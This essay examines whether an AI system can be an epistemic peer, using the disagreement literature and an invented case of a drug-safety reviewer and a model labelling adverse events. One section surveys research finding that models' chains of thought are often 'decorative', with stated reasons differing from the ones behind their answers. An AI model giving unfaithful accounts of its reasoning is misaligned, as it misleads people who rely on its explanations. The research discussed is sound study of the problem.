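# Can an AI agent be an epistemic peer? Shared concepts, predictable behaviour and trust in its judgment

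## What makes someone an epistemic peer

An epistemic peer is someone as well placed as you are to judge a given question, so that before any disagreement, neither of you is more likely to be wrong. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief.) The philosopher Gary Gutting introduced the term in a 1982 book on religious belief. Since the mid-2000s, it has been part of a wider debate in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, about what people should do when they learn that someone equally competent has reached a different conclusion. For example, two doctors might examine the same patient and reach different diagnoses, or two historians who know the same archives might disagree about whether Truman dropped the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. If neither has an advantage over the other, it is not obvious that either may keep their original belief.

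Everyone in those examples is human. AI systems now answer the same kinds of questions, often after processing the same documents as the person asking, and their answers sometimes conflict with that person's. Whether such a system can be a peer depends partly on what the system is like and partly on how "peer" is defined. Philosophers who write about disagreement do not all define it the same way.

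### Two definitions

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, starts from the reasons people have for deferring to one another. The other person may have seen more of the evidence or studied it more carefully, or may be a better judge of it. In Kelly's example, someone who finds it hard to be objective about his own work has reason to listen to a reader without that difficulty. Kelly's definition of peers excludes both kinds of difference. Two people are peers on a question if and only if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and equal in general intellectual virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias.

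In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) notes that he uses the term differently. On his definition, you count a friend as a peer about a claim if and only if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken, supposing you disagree about it. This definition doesn't mention evidence or virtues. Elga argues that however clever, honest and well informed you think your friend is, it would be odd to call her your peer on a claim if you expected her to be the one who was wrong whenever you disagreed about it.

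The condition "supposing you disagree" matters because two people with similar overall scores can differ greatly in how often they are right when they disagree. Suppose you answer 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and your friend answers 90 correctly. You are both right on 88 and both wrong on three, so you disagree on the other nine, and you are right on seven of those. Someone who knew this would not count your friend as your peer in Elga's sense, though the overall scores might suggest it.

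Kelly's definition tests for likeness and Elga's for accuracy, so two people can be peers under one and not the other. Two colleagues may have read the same file with the same intelligence and care, but one of them has a long history of getting this sort of case wrong for reasons nobody can identify. They seem to meet Kelly's conditions but not Elga's. (Kelly could answer that the bad record is a sign of some hidden difference in virtue, but then he would be using accuracy to decide who is a peer.) Conversely, a weather forecaster with half the data and better judgment may be right exactly as often as a colleague who has all of it. They can be peers by Elga's definition but not by Kelly's. The same might be true of a person and an AI system that reached its answers in a thoroughly unhuman way.

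*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025), which defends the view that peers should give ground to each other, adopts the accuracy reading and explains why peers should not be defined by their likelihood of being *rational* instead. If two copy-editors count the errors in an article and one finds 76 and the other 70, both might have reasoned impeccably from different starting assumptions. But at least one of them must have the number wrong, and that gives each a reason to worry.

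Kelly's conditions are also facts about two people, which those people may be wrong about, whereas Elga's definition concerns what you *take* the other person to be. Elga chose this definition because evidence about competence can mislead. If a wise adviser gives you every reason to think her a fool, it is reasonable to discount what she says. The question of whether an AI system is your peer can therefore have a different answer from the question of whether you may treat it as one.

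On either account, peerhood is relative to a question. Kelly notes that the same person can be more objective and thoughtful about some subjects than others, and Elga allows that you might count an adviser as a peer about arithmetic but less than a peer about euthanasia. Peerhood can also vary with circumstances. If you know that hot weather impairs your friend's thinking but not yours, you can't judge her reliability on a hot day by her usual record.

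### The restaurant bill

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) gives the standard example. Five people have dinner and agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the bill evenly. Christensen and a friend each do the sum in their heads. Christensen becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and his friend becomes highly confident that it is $45. In years of eating out together they have usually agreed, and when they have disagreed each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired tonight or has had noticeably more wine or coffee, and neither felt more or less sure of the calculation than usual.

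Christensen thinks it clear that he should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He thinks it true, though perhaps less obvious, that he should now give the two figures about equal credence. Conciliationism is the general view that learning of a peer's disagreement should move your confidence towards the peer's. The equal weight view is the form of it on which a peer's opinion counts exactly as much as your own. (Equal weight need not mean taking the average of two degrees of confidence, as both Elga and Christensen point out.)

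Elga supports the equal weight view with an example about a horse race. You and a friend whom you consider an equally good judge watch the finish. You are confident that horse A won, and she is equally confident that horse B did. If you were entitled to be 70 per cent sure that you were right, the disagreement would give you some evidence that you are the better judge, since you would have reason to think that you called this race correctly and she did not. Over a long series of such races, you could then become extremely confident that your record was better than hers just by comparing your verdicts, without ever learning the results. Elga calls this absurd, even if you really have judged the races better, because the comparison alone gives you no evidence of that.

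On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your confidence unchanged when a peer disagrees. Kelly defends this view for cases in which you have scrutinised the evidence thoroughly. If you weighed the evidence correctly and your peer did not, that difference may even make keeping your belief the only reasonable response. But whoever weighed the evidence incorrectly will feel just as entitled to keep their belief.

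The two camps differ less about the restaurant case than about how far it generalises. Christensen observes in a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, that even opponents of conciliationism usually accept his verdict on the case. He locates the real division in the independence principle, which requires you to judge whether someone is a peer, and how far to trust her opinion on this occasion, without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. The principle rules out reasoning such as "She gets $45, but the share is $43, so she has made a mistake and I can ignore her." That reasoning would let anyone dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, and would even let a layman dismiss a roomful of experts.

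The principle does not oblige you to take every answer seriously. In Christensen's variant of the story, your friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. You may keep your own answer, because you have checked it against common sense, which is much less liable to error than mental arithmetic, and you have good reason to doubt that she did the same. That is a fact about the reasoning behind your answer, and you can appeal to it without repeating that reasoning. Elga asks what you would have thought before doing the sum: if we disagree, and her answer strikes me as insane, which of us is probably wrong? Most people would say that she is. If she finds your answer equally insane, and past disagreements of this sort have gone either way, you no longer have this reason to favour your own answer.

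Critics have looked for cases in which the independence principle gives the wrong result. Justin retells one of Kelly's cases with a magazine editor, normally sensible about history, who declares that the Black Death never happened. It seems reasonable for a colleague to conclude that he is wrong because it did happen, but the principle forbids this reasoning. Christensen replies that the colleague has other grounds for discounting what he says, because he is far more likely to be joking or settling a silly bet than to have honestly misread the evidence. Kelly finds it artificial to suppose that people reason like this. Justin prefers to narrow the principle so that you need to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in doubt.

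Kelly also objects that conciliationism seems to neglect the original evidence. Suppose two peers share evidence that supports a claim to degree 0.2. One arrives at 0.2 and the other, through bad reasoning, at 0.8. If they compromise at 0.5, the fact that one of them read the evidence correctly seems to make no difference. Christensen replies that conciliationism describes the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and was never meant to correct every earlier mistake. The person who began at 0.2 has responded properly to misleading evidence, while the other still has a reason to revise, which he has ignored. This seems a fair answer, but it means you can follow the equal weight view exactly and still finish with a belief that your evidence does not support. The debate remains open. Justin records that by 2025 one philosopher had written an "obituary" for conciliationism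 and another had found "no hope" for it, while he defends it as a working hypothesis.

### Peers, authorities and instruments

An epistemic authority is a source better placed than you on a question, to which you may have reason to defer. Elga gives an exact definition of the extreme case, which he calls treating someone as an expert. Let H be any claim about the weather. You treat a forecaster as an expert if

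P(H | the forecaster's probability for H is x) = x,

where P is your own probability. If you learn that she puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent, yours becomes 60 per cent too. Suppose, though, that you have been secretly seeding the clouds and that she, not knowing this, gives rain only 5 per cent. You should then adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga's name for someone you treat like this is a guru: you defer to her judgment though not to her information. Complete deference is rare on his account. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Ordinary authorities are "epistemic superiors", people you think more likely than you to be right when you disagree, but by no means certain to be.

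A measuring instrument can be as reliable as another source without being an epistemic peer. Christensen imagines that his watch reads 4:10 while his friend's watch, which is the same make and age and has an equally good record, reads 4:20. He should trust both watches less than before, and it doesn't matter that one of them is his. The same reasoning applies in the restaurant case. But the friend's watch isn't a peer, because it hasn't considered any evidence, and Kelly's second condition, about thoughtfulness and freedom from bias, doesn't apply to it. An instrument can even be more reliable than the people who disagree. When Christensen and his friend disagreed in the past, they used a calculator to find out who was right.

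So equal reliability alone does not make a source a peer. Elga's definition concerns friends and advisers, and he assumes that they evaluate the claim. A person who only needs to know how far to move her confidence may not care whether a source is a peer or just equally reliable, since equally good track records count equally whether they belong to people or to watches. The difference matters more if she wants to ask the source for reasons, or to learn whether it has noticed something she missed.

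### Whether anyone meets the definition

Gelfert (2011), in *Who is an epistemic peer?*, complains that philosophers have argued about how to respond to peers without paying enough attention to what a peer is, and that many definitions build in an answer about the correct response. Elga's definition shows how this can happen. If counting a friend as a peer means thinking that you would be equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement, then giving her view equal weight when you do disagree seems to follow from the definition alone. Elga needs the further claim that your detailed reasoning about the question must not change that estimate, which his opponents deny. On the other side, a philosopher who stops counting people as peers as soon as they disagree with him never has to respond to disagreement from a peer. Gelfert proposes that peers should have a comparable awareness of the character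 and limits of their own knowledge.

Another complaint is that a strict definition leaves hardly any peers. Kelly anticipated this and compares peerhood to being the same height. No two people are equal if measured finely enough, but everyday standards are loose enough for the comparison to be useful. Elgin, in *Persistent disagreement*, regards the strict notion as an idealisation because people's education, abilities and evidence vary so much. She prefers to count as peers those who have "pretty much the same" evidence, reasoning powers, training and background information. Because peerhood is only a comparison, peers need not be competent. Elgin describes two people who know almost nothing about economics and disagree about whether Liberia's use of the US dollar weakens the currency. They are peers, and both should suspend judgment because neither knows enough to judge.

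In his doctoral thesis, *Disagreement and Change of View*, Lougheed (2019) complains that definitions of peerhood across the literature are often vague, and that the precise ones are usually so strict that no real disagreement fits them. In an article from the same year, Lougheed (2019) examines a later version of Elgin's account, on which two scientists can be peers because they have the same reasoning abilities, and can still disagree because they have different reasoning *styles*. He objects that the difference in style would then explain the disagreement, so perhaps neither scientist would need to suspect that they had made a mistake.

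The objection is weaker on Elga's definition than on Kelly's. Christensen gives another example, in which two doctors disagree about a patient because one gives more weight to a theory's simplicity and the other to its fit with the data. As a result, one is 65 per cent confident in theory A and the other 35 per cent. The difference in weighting fully explains their disagreement but does not show whose weighting went wrong. If the first doctor thinks her colleague's weighting generally leads to equally accurate beliefs, she has no reason to expect her own to be more accurate this time. Christensen originally tied this argument to the assumption that a body of evidence permits only one fully rational response, but he has since told the online magazine 3:16 that he thinks that assumption and conciliationism are "pretty much separate issues". If he is right, how much two judges should move each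 other depends more on what one knows about their accuracy than on how alike they are.

### Language models and an invented case

Most current AI agents run on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. In training, the computer feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word or word fragment with the one that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right one more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can generate text. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and the surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the program usually picks partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. Developers normally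 train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An agent is such a model together with software that executes some of its output, such as a search or a command, and feeds the result back to the model.

Suppose a safety reviewer at a drug company has 200 reports of things that went wrong after someone took a medicine. She must decide whether each report describes a "serious" adverse event. A language model receives the same reports and the same instruction, and labels each report "serious" or "not serious". The reviewer does not see the model's answers until she has finished, and the model never receives hers.

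In drug regulation, "serious" has a fixed meaning. The US Food and Drug Administration counts an adverse event as serious if the patient dies or is in danger of dying, if the event leads to a hospital admission or prolongs one, or if it causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other medically important events also count if they may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. Even a mild allergic reaction is serious if doctors admit the patient to hospital because of it. "Severe" describes how intense an event is, so a severe headache that passes by the evening with no further consequences is not a serious event. In ordinary English people often use the two words interchangeably, and developers train language models on text that contains plenty of both the regulatory and the ordinary uses.

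To apply Kelly's definition in the invented case, the reviewer would have to compare her familiarity with the evidence to the model's. Both have the same 200 reports, but she also has years of conversations with doctors, and the model's training text included more medical writing than she could read in a lifetime. She would then have to decide what counts as thoughtfulness in a neural network. Elga's definition gives her a shorter question to answer: setting aside her reasoning about the disputed reports, does she expect the model to be right about half the time when they disagree? Under the independence principle, she can't answer by rereading a disputed report and noticing that the model got it wrong, so she needs other grounds. She also needs to know whether the word "serious" in the model's output is a judgment about the patient or something closer to an instrument reading, like the time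 on a watch.

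## Whether a machine has judgments to weigh

People usually decide whom to treat as a peer by watching what others do. The reviewer can't inspect a colleague's mind to check that he is thoughtful and unbiased, so she judges him by what he writes, how he answers questions and how often he turns out to be right. This suggests an argument for accepting machines as peers. If an AI system meets every condition we set for a human, it would be inconsistent to refuse it the same status just because it is a machine. The argument depends on functional similarity, which means that two agents play similar roles or give similar answers, whatever goes on inside them.

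Pelczar goes further in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that an artefact whose inputs and outputs have a structure comparable to a human brain's could have a conscious, intelligent mind, regardless of its internal workings. The argument about peers depends only on the weaker claim that the conditions for being a peer concern what a judge can do.

### A taxi driver and his navigation app

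Murcia Carbonell (2024), in *¿Es la inteligencia artificial doxástica un igual epistémico?*, tests the argument on what he calls "doxastic" AI ("doxastic" means concerning belief). By this he means any AI that reproduces the kind of output people give when they believe something, such as a diagnosis or a recommended route. ChatGPT and Google Maps both count, and a face-recognition system does not. He collects three conditions from the literature on human peers:

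- Evidential equality: both parties know the evidence and arguments that bear on the question.
- Cognitive equality: both are equally good at evaluating that evidence.
- Full disclosure: both have shared all their evidence and arguments.

The first two are close to Kelly's definition. Murcia Carbonell treats all three as parts of one assessment, so a candidate who fails any of them is not a peer.

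His example is Javier, an experienced taxi driver whose passenger wants to get to the airport as quickly as possible. Javier could follow Google Maps, which would make the app his superior or at least an authority. He could also leave it off and trust only himself. In the relevant case, he works out a route, gets one from the app and compares them. His routes and the app's have usually agreed in the past. Is he making a mistake if he treats the app as a peer?

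Murcia Carbonell thinks the app meets the first condition. The app uses records of past journeys and live information about traffic, accidents and weather, which Javier doesn't have in his head. But Murcia Carbonell argues that this evidence is public, since Javier could look at the traffic authority's website, ring another driver or listen to the news, and that the app's greater speed and storage make no difference. This seems too quick, because Javier also has evidence that the app lacks. As Murcia Carbonell himself points out, a driver may know that his car overheats in the city centre, or that people looking for parking tend to hold up a certain street. Besides, Kelly's definition requires familiarity with the evidence, and Javier isn't familiar with evidence just because he could look it up.

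On the second condition, he concedes that the app has no intelligence or character traits and that its computations differ from a brain's. But nobody can fully verify another person's intellectual virtues, and he notes that philosophers increasingly rely on track records. If you find clean plates in a kitchen, you can't easily tell whether a person or a dishwasher washed them. If an intellectual virtue is just an ability to produce true beliefs efficiently and consistently, a machine that reliably gives true answers has something equivalent. He adds that whether the machine has genuine beliefs doesn't matter for this purpose.

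Murcia Carbonell thinks the systems fail only the condition of full disclosure. Some philosophers hold that disclosure matters for having a real disagreement but not for being a peer. He disagrees, because the first two conditions describe a judge's abilities in general, and only disclosure shows how the judge used them to get from the evidence to a particular belief. He compares disclosure to a card player showing his hand so that the others can see whether he was bluffing.

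He sees three problems when an AI system reveals its opinion. First, he says that nobody can trace how a deep neural network reached its answer, or even say whose opinion the answer is, since it blends the behaviour of many people. Second, he argues that the system doesn't know what it is answering. It gives the opinion that best fits its data and may answer the same question differently the next time. If someone asks for its grounds, it offers an alternative answer, describes itself as a mere machine or cites someone else's authority. Third, he argues that it doesn't assert anything, because it has no commitment to its answers and can't satisfy the usual norms of assertion, such as the rule that you should assert only what you know. By the same reasoning, he denies that it is an epistemic authority.

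Only the complaint about tracing concerns disclosure. Even with every step of its computation disclosed, a system would still have no knowledge or beliefs on his view. But when he discussed cognitive equality, he said that genuine belief was unnecessary. If belief is necessary, the app should have failed the second condition. Otherwise, most of the case against the app depends on whether anyone can find out how it reached its answers.

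### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Murcia Carbonell was describing the chatbots of early 2024. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train many models to reason before they answer, by writing a series of intermediate steps called a "chain of thought". During training, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to make high-scoring attempts more probable. For a mathematics problem, the score can depend on whether the final answer is correct. By early 2026, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning models that anyone could download had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters.

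Two parts of the 2024 description therefore need revising. If training rewards correct answers, an unpopular correct answer scores higher than a popular wrong one, so these systems no longer just give the most widely accepted opinion. They also give reasons for their answers, often at length. But full disclosure requires the reasons that led to the answer, not just plausible ones. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" when it gives those reasons.

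*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on 16 leading models, which judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and solved school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed, presented each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to produce the answer, and shuffled the sentences to see whether their order mattered. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative". In models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, the answer depended on the steps more often. Generating more visible reasoning did not have this effect by itself. Grok-4's "reasoning" mode scored only 1.4 per cent on the film reviews, lower than its ordinary mode.

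A low score on this test doesn't always mean that the stated reasons are false. Suppose the model in the invented case labels a report "serious" and gives two reasons: the patient was in danger of dying, and the hospital admitted her. Either reason is sufficient under the regulatory definition, so deleting one should not change the label. An accurate explanation could therefore score low because it contains more than one sufficient reason. The mathematics problems partly avoid this difficulty, since each step of a calculation often depends on the one before.

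Other work gives further grounds for caution. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that what a model writes in its working can diverge from what it writes in its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) links faithfulness to how a prompt signals that someone prefers a certain answer. The measurements are also uncertain. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the measured rate of faithfulness depends on the classifier researchers use to decide whether an explanation is faithful. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence of what goes on inside them. However, *Lie to Me* cites research in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasons.

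So a machine may be able to disclose its reasons, but the reasons it prints may not be the ones behind its judgment. The reviewer would need evidence about her own model on this task. She could get some evidence by altering the facts it cites and checking whether its labels change.

### The case against machine judgment

A more basic objection is that a language model has no judgments to disclose. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, divide human judgment into seven stages and match each with a stage in a language model's processing. They find a fundamental difference at every one.

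| Difference | How people judge | How a language model produces an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | They begin with perception and social contact | It begins with text |
| Parsing | They recognise objects, people and intentions | Software cuts the text into fragments |
| Experience | They use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | It uses statistical associations |
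| Motivation | Emotions, goals and values guide them | It has no aims of its own |
| Causality | They reason about causes and about what might have happened instead | It depends on correlations |
| Metacognition | They notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | It must always produce an output |
| Value | Their judgments express commitments, and errors cost them something | It predicts probable words and has nothing at stake |

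Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk through a network of possible words. They argue that nothing in the process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, so the model does not form or revise beliefs. They use the word "Epistemia" for what happens when plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel that they know something without having judged it. This can happen even when every answer is correct. If they are right, the reviewer's model could match her accuracy and still not be her peer, because only she would have made a judgment.

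Other sceptics about machine belief make more limited claims. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also denies that these systems have unified beliefs or intentions, but grants that they have rich internal representations and can apply what they have learned to new areas. It says "functional understanding", roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, is different from the understanding that comes from having a body and experiences. The table cannot show this distinction. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that deep disagreements about what language and cognition are underlie the dispute over whether these models have human-like capacities or only do shallow pattern matching. If so, further test results alone are unlikely to settle the dispute.

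In *Beyond Epistemia* (July 2026), Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. They argue that it sets a complete human being, with a body, colleagues, a history and institutions that correct her mistakes, against a bare model without the search tools, instructions and human checks that normally surround it. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the choice of what to compare. People also reason from correlations, misjudge their own confidence and rationalise conclusions they reached for other reasons. Much of their reliability comes from written records, replication and review by others.

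Their deeper objection is that the stages don't correspond. Moving a pen may be necessary for writing a legal argument, but it isn't a poor version of interpreting the argument, and cutting text into fragments isn't a poor version of perceiving a situation. In their view, the whole practice of requesting, interpreting, checking and using a generated text is what matters. They imagine two doctors who use the same model. One uses only the model. The other uses it within a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the generated summary, displays conflicts between sources and makes the doctor verify each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second arrangement makes errors easier to catch.

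Cabitza and Colombo agree that present systems are not knowers comparable to people, so this reply doesn't make the model a judge. But it does affect what the reviewer should assess. A record of accuracy applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, tools and checks, and it may not hold if any of them changes. Their view also makes the idea of a machine peer harder to apply, because a peer is a separate party with its own answer. If the reviewer checks and corrects the model's labels, the final labels are partly hers. In the invented case, she avoids this by finishing her own labels before she sees the model's.

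### Assertion and respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a sceptical conclusion through moral philosophy. He uses "assertion" as a technical term for speech that passes on knowledge as part of a joint inquiry. When assertion goes well, the speaker cooperates with the listener, which on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation means contributing what their shared purpose requires at each stage. Almotahari argues that a cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect", a disposition to take proper account of the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.

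In a joint activity, discursive respect calls for respect in return. If you do your part and I don't do mine, I am taking advantage of you. Almotahari applies this point to chatbots. If I walk away while you are talking to me, I owe you an explanation or an apology, but if I close a browser tab while a chatbot is answering me, I owe it nothing. If it had discursive respect for me, I would owe it some in return. He concludes that it has none, so it can't be a cooperative speaker or make assertions. It might still pass on knowledge, but the way a reliable clock or a monkey's alarm call does.

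The argument seems weakest at the step from "I owe it nothing" to "it has no respect for me". Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to weigh something properly and act on it. A system might have that disposition and still be owed nothing because it cannot be harmed. He suggests that being owed discursive respect depends on being vulnerable to a certain kind of harm. He would answer that a disposition which creates no obligation is not respect, since creating an obligation is part of what respect does in a conversation. But then the argument shows only that chatbots lack a moral standing that human speakers have, not that they fail to take account of what the listener wants to know.

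The conclusion also doesn't deny that language models have judgments. Almotahari says his reasoning is compatible with their having knowledge of the world, although he uses it to doubt that they understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. And peers can disagree without asserting anything to each other. Suppose Christensen's friend had written $45 on a napkin for her own use and Christensen happened to see it. He would have the same reason to doubt his own figure of $43, even though she had told him nothing. Murcia Carbonell himself notes that two people can disagree without ever having a disagreement, as a modern professor may disagree with David Hume. It is therefore hard to see why a peer must be able to make assertions.

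### The case for machine belief

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view, that language models such as ChatGPT understand, know, believe, want and intend things. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their description of ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then add general assumptions about how mental states go together: answering a question implies knowing something, knowing it implies believing it, and acting implies having an intention. From a few such observations and these assumptions, they conclude that ChatGPT has a complete set of mental states.

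Cappelen and Dever also respond to two common objections. The first is that a language model is "just" autocomplete. They compare this to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just woven linen and cotton, which describes the material accurately but doesn't show that the bill has no value. A more careful sceptic might claim that text prediction explains everything the system does. They reply that this either admits that the system understands questions, if "everything" includes understanding them, or simply assumes that it doesn't.

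The other objection is that models make bizarre mistakes. Such mistakes can count against a system's reliability, but they aren't good evidence that it has no beliefs. Children make things up, give irrelevant answers and refuse to defend what they say, yet nobody infers that they have no minds. Aliens with perfect memories would likewise be wrong to conclude that humans are mindless just because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

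These replies defeat some arguments against machine belief, but they don't show that machines have beliefs. The positive case depends on whether "ChatGPT understood the question" is literally true. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter arguing that it is neither loose talk nor pretence. Almotahari points out that we also say a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, and nobody supposes that it has the kind of thought a person has. An opponent could accept every link from answering to knowing to believing, and still deny that ChatGPT answers in the sense needed for the first link. Cappelen and Dever say their argument doesn't depend on functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so they can't settle the matter just by pointing to what the system does. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that their defence of machine minds is unusually broad but takes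 no position on consciousness.

### Modelling the machine as a witness

A person who has to label 200 reports can't wait for philosophers to agree about this. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) proposes a way to proceed without an answer. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and Bell assumes that present AI systems have no intentions, so on those accounts they don't testify. But they often do what an expert, an adviser or a colleague would do, and so they raise familiar questions about when to rely on them. Bell suggests that we reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, as a scientist reasons with a model, and then apply the conclusion to the system itself.

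The method has limits, which Bell takes from the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. The person in the model and the AI system must resemble each other in observable ways. The feature that interests us must depend on those resemblances, and no known difference between the two may interfere with it. Suppose you have to choose between two AI systems in a field you know nothing about. With two human experts, you would ask about their track records, their possible biases and whether other experts agreed with them, but you wouldn't need to know whether either was sincere. The answers matter because they indicate who is likely to be right, and they matter with machines for the same reason.

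He finds the same pattern in an argument by the philosopher Amber Ross about opaque systems. Laypeople often can't follow an expert's reasoning or assess her evidence, but they may still be justified in deferring to her. Ross concludes that a system's opacity doesn't automatically make it wrong to rely on it. This is only a partial reply to Murcia Carbonell's demand for full disclosure, because a patient defers to a doctor as an authority, while peers would normally expect to be able to examine each other's reasons.

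Bell contrasts his method with attempts to revise the concepts. On Bell's account, Rico Hauswald redefines an epistemic authority as anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that you should adopt the attitude it suggests. An authority then needn't have beliefs or give testimony. Bell objects that a tree's rings would be an authority on its age, so the definition reduces authority to reliability. Ori Freiman leaves the existing concept of testimony alone and introduces a new one, "AI-testimony". An output counts if it states or implies a claim, no human was directly involved in producing it, and it strikes people much as human testimony does. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays with language models and submits one as her own. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Freiman's definition might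 exclude the essay because the student chose it.

Bell's other complaint, that new definitions don't help us decide when to rely on a machine, is more damaging than these counterexamples. Even if everyone agreed to call the reviewer's model an authority, or its labels AI-testimony, she would still have to find out how often the model was right. Bell's method gives her a way to begin, but how much it can transfer depends on which definition of a peer she uses. On Elga's definition, a track record means the same thing for a person and a machine. Kelly's definition also depends on how a judge works inside, and Bell admits that his method is least suited to such questions.

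### Belief or only accuracy

If Elga's condition is enough, a peer may not need beliefs at all. When Murcia Carbonell discusses the app as a possible authority, she compares it to an instrument that measures truth as a thermostat measures temperature. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White had already asked whether people should regard one another this way. He says that I treat you as a thermometer when I use your beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. He asks whether I should treat myself the same way, comparing our beliefs as an outsider would compare two thermometers. If so, it seems I can't favour my own reading without some prior reason to think I am more accurate than you.

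In *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010), David Enoch argues that we cannot and should not treat ourselves merely as devices with a certain chance of being right. We have to form our beliefs from our own point of view and can't step outside it completely. He thinks the main motivation for the equal weight view is the picture of ourselves as such devices.

Neither position gives the reviewer a reason to discount the model's answer because the model lacks beliefs. If she should treat herself and others as thermometers, only accuracy matters, as it did for Christensen's two watches. If Enoch is right, her own view has a special role in her thinking, but that role sets it apart from a human colleague's view just as much as from the model's answer.

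Belief, or something that plays the same role, matters more for deciding whether the model has *evaluated* the evidence. Even here, the reviewer may be able to avoid the largest questions about minds. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends keeping words such as "belief" for carefully specified functional roles, and she could specify one. Suppose one of the invented reports says that a patient was admitted to hospital for a mild allergic reaction. She deletes the admission and runs the model again several times, because its answers vary. Then she restores the admission and changes an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's initials. If the label changes from "serious" to "not serious" in the first test and stays the same in the second, it depends on the right part of the evidence. A watch could not pass a comparable test, because no report about the time of day would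 move its hands. Passing would not show that the model has beliefs in the sense that Cappelen and Dever defend, but it would give the reviewer some reason to treat the label as an assessment of the report.

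## Checking that the person and the machine mean the same thing

Two people contradict each other only if one accepts a claim that the other rejects. A Londoner may say that a flat is on the first floor and a New Yorker that it is on the second, though both know it is one flight up. They use the words differently, so both are right, and neither has reason to change their mind about where the flat is. Conciliationists and their steadfast opponents both assume that the disagreement is real. If the model's label means something different from the reviewer's, she has no reason to move her confidence towards it, however reliable the model is.

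Missing this can badly distort a score. Suppose that 60 of the 200 reports in the invented case describe events that are both serious and severe, 40 describe events that are only severe, 40 describe events that are only serious, and 60 describe events that are neither. Suppose also that the model treats "serious" as if it meant "severe" and judges severity without error.

| Reports | Correct label under the regulatory definition | The model's label |
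|---|---|---|
| 60 serious and severe | serious | serious |
| 60 neither | not serious | not serious |
| 40 severe only | not serious | serious |
| 40 serious only | serious | not serious |

The model scores 120 out of 200, when tossing a coin would score about 100. The reviewer might conclude that it can barely read a medical report, although it has sorted all 200 correctly by intensity. She can't tell from the totals that anything is wrong, because the model labels 100 reports "serious" and exactly 100 are. Its 80 apparent errors exist only because it uses the word differently. Its correct labels also rest on intensity, so when an event is both serious and severe, the model labels it correctly but for the wrong reason.

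### Dropping the disputed word

The classic example of a verbal dispute comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once the people arguing make this distinction, their disagreement ends. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly because of that.

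People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't depend on definitions, the "method of elimination":

1. Ban the suspect word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute. (Roughly, it is part of the dispute if settling it either way would settle the dispute too.)
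3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there is none, it is, unless the language has simply run out of words for stating the issue.

To run the test on the report of a mild allergic reaction, the reviewer bans "serious" and "severe" and asks the model plainer questions. Did the patient die? Was the patient admitted to a hospital? How intense were the symptoms? The reviewer should ask in a fresh session, so that the model's earlier label isn't part of the text it is continuing. If the model answers that the patient wasn't admitted, it has misread the report, and the disagreement is substantive. If its answers match the reviewer's on every question, for this report and the other 79, they disagreed only about the meaning of a word.

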